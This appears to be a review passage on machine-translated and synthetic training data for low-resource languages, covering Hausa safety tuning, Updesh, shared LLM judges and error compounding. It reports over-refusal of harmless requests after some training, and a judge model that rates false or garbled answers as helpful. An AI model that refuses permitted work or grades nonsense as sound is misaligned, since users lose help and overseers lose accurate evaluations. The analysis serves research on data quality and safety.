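| Training | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness (0–1) | Language quality of refusals (0–1) |
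|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| Imitation, 3,000 corrected | 100% | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| Imitation, all 10,000 | 100% | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| Imitation then DPO, 3,000 corrected | 100% | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| Imitation then DPO, all 10,000 | 100% | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

The perfect refusal rates are meaningless because rambling, incoherent answers counted as refusals. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, for example, the untrained model rambled about the shop in broken Hausa. A developer who looked only at the first column would conclude that the model needed no safety training and that none of the datasets did any harm.

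Adding 7,000 uncorrected translations to the imitation training seems to have helped on every other measure. But it also more than tripled the amount of data, and the team didn't train a model on 3,000 uncorrected examples, so the value of the corrections is unknown. The extra data did little for DPO. Lemofouet and colleagues explain that the uncorrected pairs contrasted two safe answers instead of a safe one and an unsafe one. Translation can thus remove the contrast a preference pair is meant to teach, even if both answers are readable.

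Some of the apparent gain may also be false. The model trained on all 10,000 examples described *dahu*, a millet dish, as an organisation that looks after animals, and it made up a name when asked who the emir of Kano was. Gemini rated both answers helpful and of high quality. It also gave top marks to another model's refusal, which told the would-be candle thief, in Hausa, to "avoid something good". The training may have taught the models to write nonsense more fluently, which would raise their scores from Gemini.

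Other safety studies don't establish how translation errors affect the trained model. *MPO* (2025) trained models on 700 preference pairs, most of them machine-translated, and then measured how often harmful requests succeeded. It compared training methods on the same data, so it can't show what effect cleaner data would have had. However, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, reports a case where naively translated training data reduced performance.

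Average safety scores can also hide a near-complete failure in one language. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), harmful requests to Qwen-3-8B after DPO succeeded 19.5% of the time on average across all languages, but about 95% of the time in Swahili, which was probably not in the training data.

### Updesh's trained models

Chitale and colleagues trained two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, on Updesh and on three existing instruction datasets. In the table, the understanding score is the average accuracy on eight multiple-choice test sets, and the generation score is the average chrF on translation and summarisation.

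| Training data | Llama, understanding | Llama, generation | Phi-4, understanding | Phi-4, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 8.9 | 53.2 | 34.2 |
| Bactrian-X | 45.4 | 23.8 | 49.3 | 24.5 |
| IndicAlign | 42.1 | 15.7 | 51.7 | 13.8 |
| Aya Collection | 42.7 | 9.7 | 54.4 | 13.9 |
| Updesh | 42.9 | 36.4 | 56.6 | 36.6 |

Updesh comes first in three of the four columns, but the generation scores should be interpreted with caution. Updesh's native part includes translation and summarising exercises, which are also the tasks being tested. Some of the competing scores may also be low because the model answered in the wrong format. After training on IndicAlign, Phi-4's score for translating into English fell from 56.6 to 0.6, and the model is unlikely to have forgotten that much. Even Updesh made Phi-4 worse at translating conversations, lowering its score from about 33 to 28.

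Chitale and colleagues also trained models on each part of Updesh separately. Phi-4's generation score fell from 28.6 to 1.8 after training on only the translated part, but rose to 32.0 with only the native part, almost the same as with both (32.7). Llama scored much higher with both parts (32.3) than with only the native part (19.7) or only the translated part (8.2). They conclude that writing data from native sources is better than simply translating it.

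Translation errors may have caused the collapse, but this comparison can't establish that. The translated part is more than three times as large as the native one and contains no translation or summarising exercises, so the choice of tasks could be the cause instead. The paper also gives two figures for Phi-4's drop, 37.06 points in the text and 30.86 in the table. The team didn't compare filtered with unfiltered data, but the filter removed only about 1% of the examples, so that comparison would probably have shown no difference.

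### When the same judge grades the data and the model

To test how useful the models were in daily life, Chitale and colleagues collected 4,399 questions about health, education, money and law in 11 Indian languages. GPT-4o chose the better of two models' answers in 91,982 comparisons. The model trained on Updesh with a shorter maximum text length won 71% of its comparisons, compared with 67% for IndicAlign, 62% for standard Updesh and 9% for Aya Collection.

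GPT-4o's ratings of fluency and consistency of character in the Updesh data had matched native speakers' ratings only 45–60% of the time, so speakers might have ranked these models differently. The Phi-4 model trained only on translated data had a generation score of 1.8 but still won 46% of its comparisons. Either the benchmark scored a usable model too low, or GPT-4o rated broken text too highly. Chitale and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would better indicate quality and leave it for future work.

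GPT-4o didn't filter the Updesh data, but a developer could easily use the same judge to filter training data and grade the trained model. The judge would then miss the same errors both times. If it accepts an invented verb ending, the ending stays in the training data, the model learns it, and the judge accepts it again in the model's answers. Paul and colleagues' fluency test had this problem, because the model that graded the Hindi had also filtered the training data.

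Test questions can cause the same trouble even without a judge. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested models on Greek school mathematics, using 250 problems translated by people and many more translated by a commercial model from the same family that had produced the training data.

| Model | Human translations | Machine translations |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 95.6% | 90.7% |
| Trained on reasoning examples | 93.6% | 95.3% |

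The trained model appears to be 4.6 points better than the base model on the machine translations, but it is two points worse on the human ones. The two-point difference is only five problems and could be chance, but the base model's drop is too large to be chance. The likely reason is that the trained model was familiar with that family's style of Greek. A search for test questions in the training data would not have found this, because the questions were new.

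### How errors build up over generations

Developers often use a trained model to write the next dataset. In *Kakugo* (2026), one large teacher model writes and translates the training data for a small one, and the translated part is checked only for format and length. If the small model then became a generator, it would have been trained on data containing the teacher's mistakes.

Suppose each new model copies all the defects in its training data and adds new ones to 5% of the sound examples. A dataset in which 10% of examples are defective would reach about 23% after three generations.

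Training tends to remove occasional errors and strengthen those that the generator makes consistently. For example, if a model always picks the most likely word, it will use the wrong ending for a certain verb form every time when 60% of the training examples that need that form have the wrong ending, but never when only 20% do.

Filtering with the same judge makes this worse. In the earlier example, seven in ten defects came from gaps that the judge shared with the generator, and the judge caught 10% of those and 80% of the rest. Out of 3,000 defects, 1,890 from shared gaps and 180 others would survive. If the next model reproduced the surviving defects in the same proportions, the judge's catch rate would fall from 31% to about 16%, because the first round had already removed most of the errors it could detect.

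These figures are only illustrations, and none of the training studies followed errors into a second generation. The precautions take little effort compared with retraining. A developer can record which model wrote each example, keep some human-written text in every round, and audit each new dataset in full even if the previous one passed. *LuxInstruct* (2025) suggests another way to limit the copying. It pairs instructions in other languages with Luxembourgish answers drawn from native material, which avoids machine-translated answers.

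### How much noise is tolerable

Some evidence suggests that moderate noise does little harm when data is scarce. Paul and colleagues' filter brought no clear benefit, and the Hausa models improved with thousands of uncorrected translations. Zhu and colleagues, cited in *Improving Translation Quality by Selecting Better Data for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), found that noise in an under-represented language did less damage than noise in English. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), unfiltered web text eventually trained better models than any filtered version, but this was in pre-training and required a large enough model and enough training.

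Noise can also do more harm when data is scarce. *Adding Robust Code-Switching Capabilities to High Performance Multilingual ASR* (2026) filtered synthetic speech to train a speech recogniser and found that quality mattered most when there was little data. *Does Synthetic Data Help Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages?* (2025) tested models that find names in text. Further training on synthetic data sometimes made a model worse than one trained only on a related language, though data from GPT-4 helped in four Niger-Congo languages.

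The favourable results also come mostly from tests that would miss the worst defects. For example, a mathematics benchmark doesn't detect a rude pronoun, and a check on the number of paragraphs doesn't detect a wrong dose. The Hausa study did examine language and safety, but its judge rewarded false answers. These studies support the claim that noisy data can raise benchmark scores, but not that the noise is harmless to the people who will use the model.

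The kind of defect probably matters more than the overall defect rate. A developer can tolerate scattered awkward sentences in ordinary examples if native speakers like the resulting model at least as much. Errors that the generator makes consistently are harder to tolerate, because generating more data only repeats them. Reversed preferences and wrong safety labels are too dangerous to leave in just because the model scores well on a benchmark. Even a native-speaker test may miss their effects, since a model that gives no harmful answers to 200 dangerous requests could still answer 1.5% of such requests harmfully.
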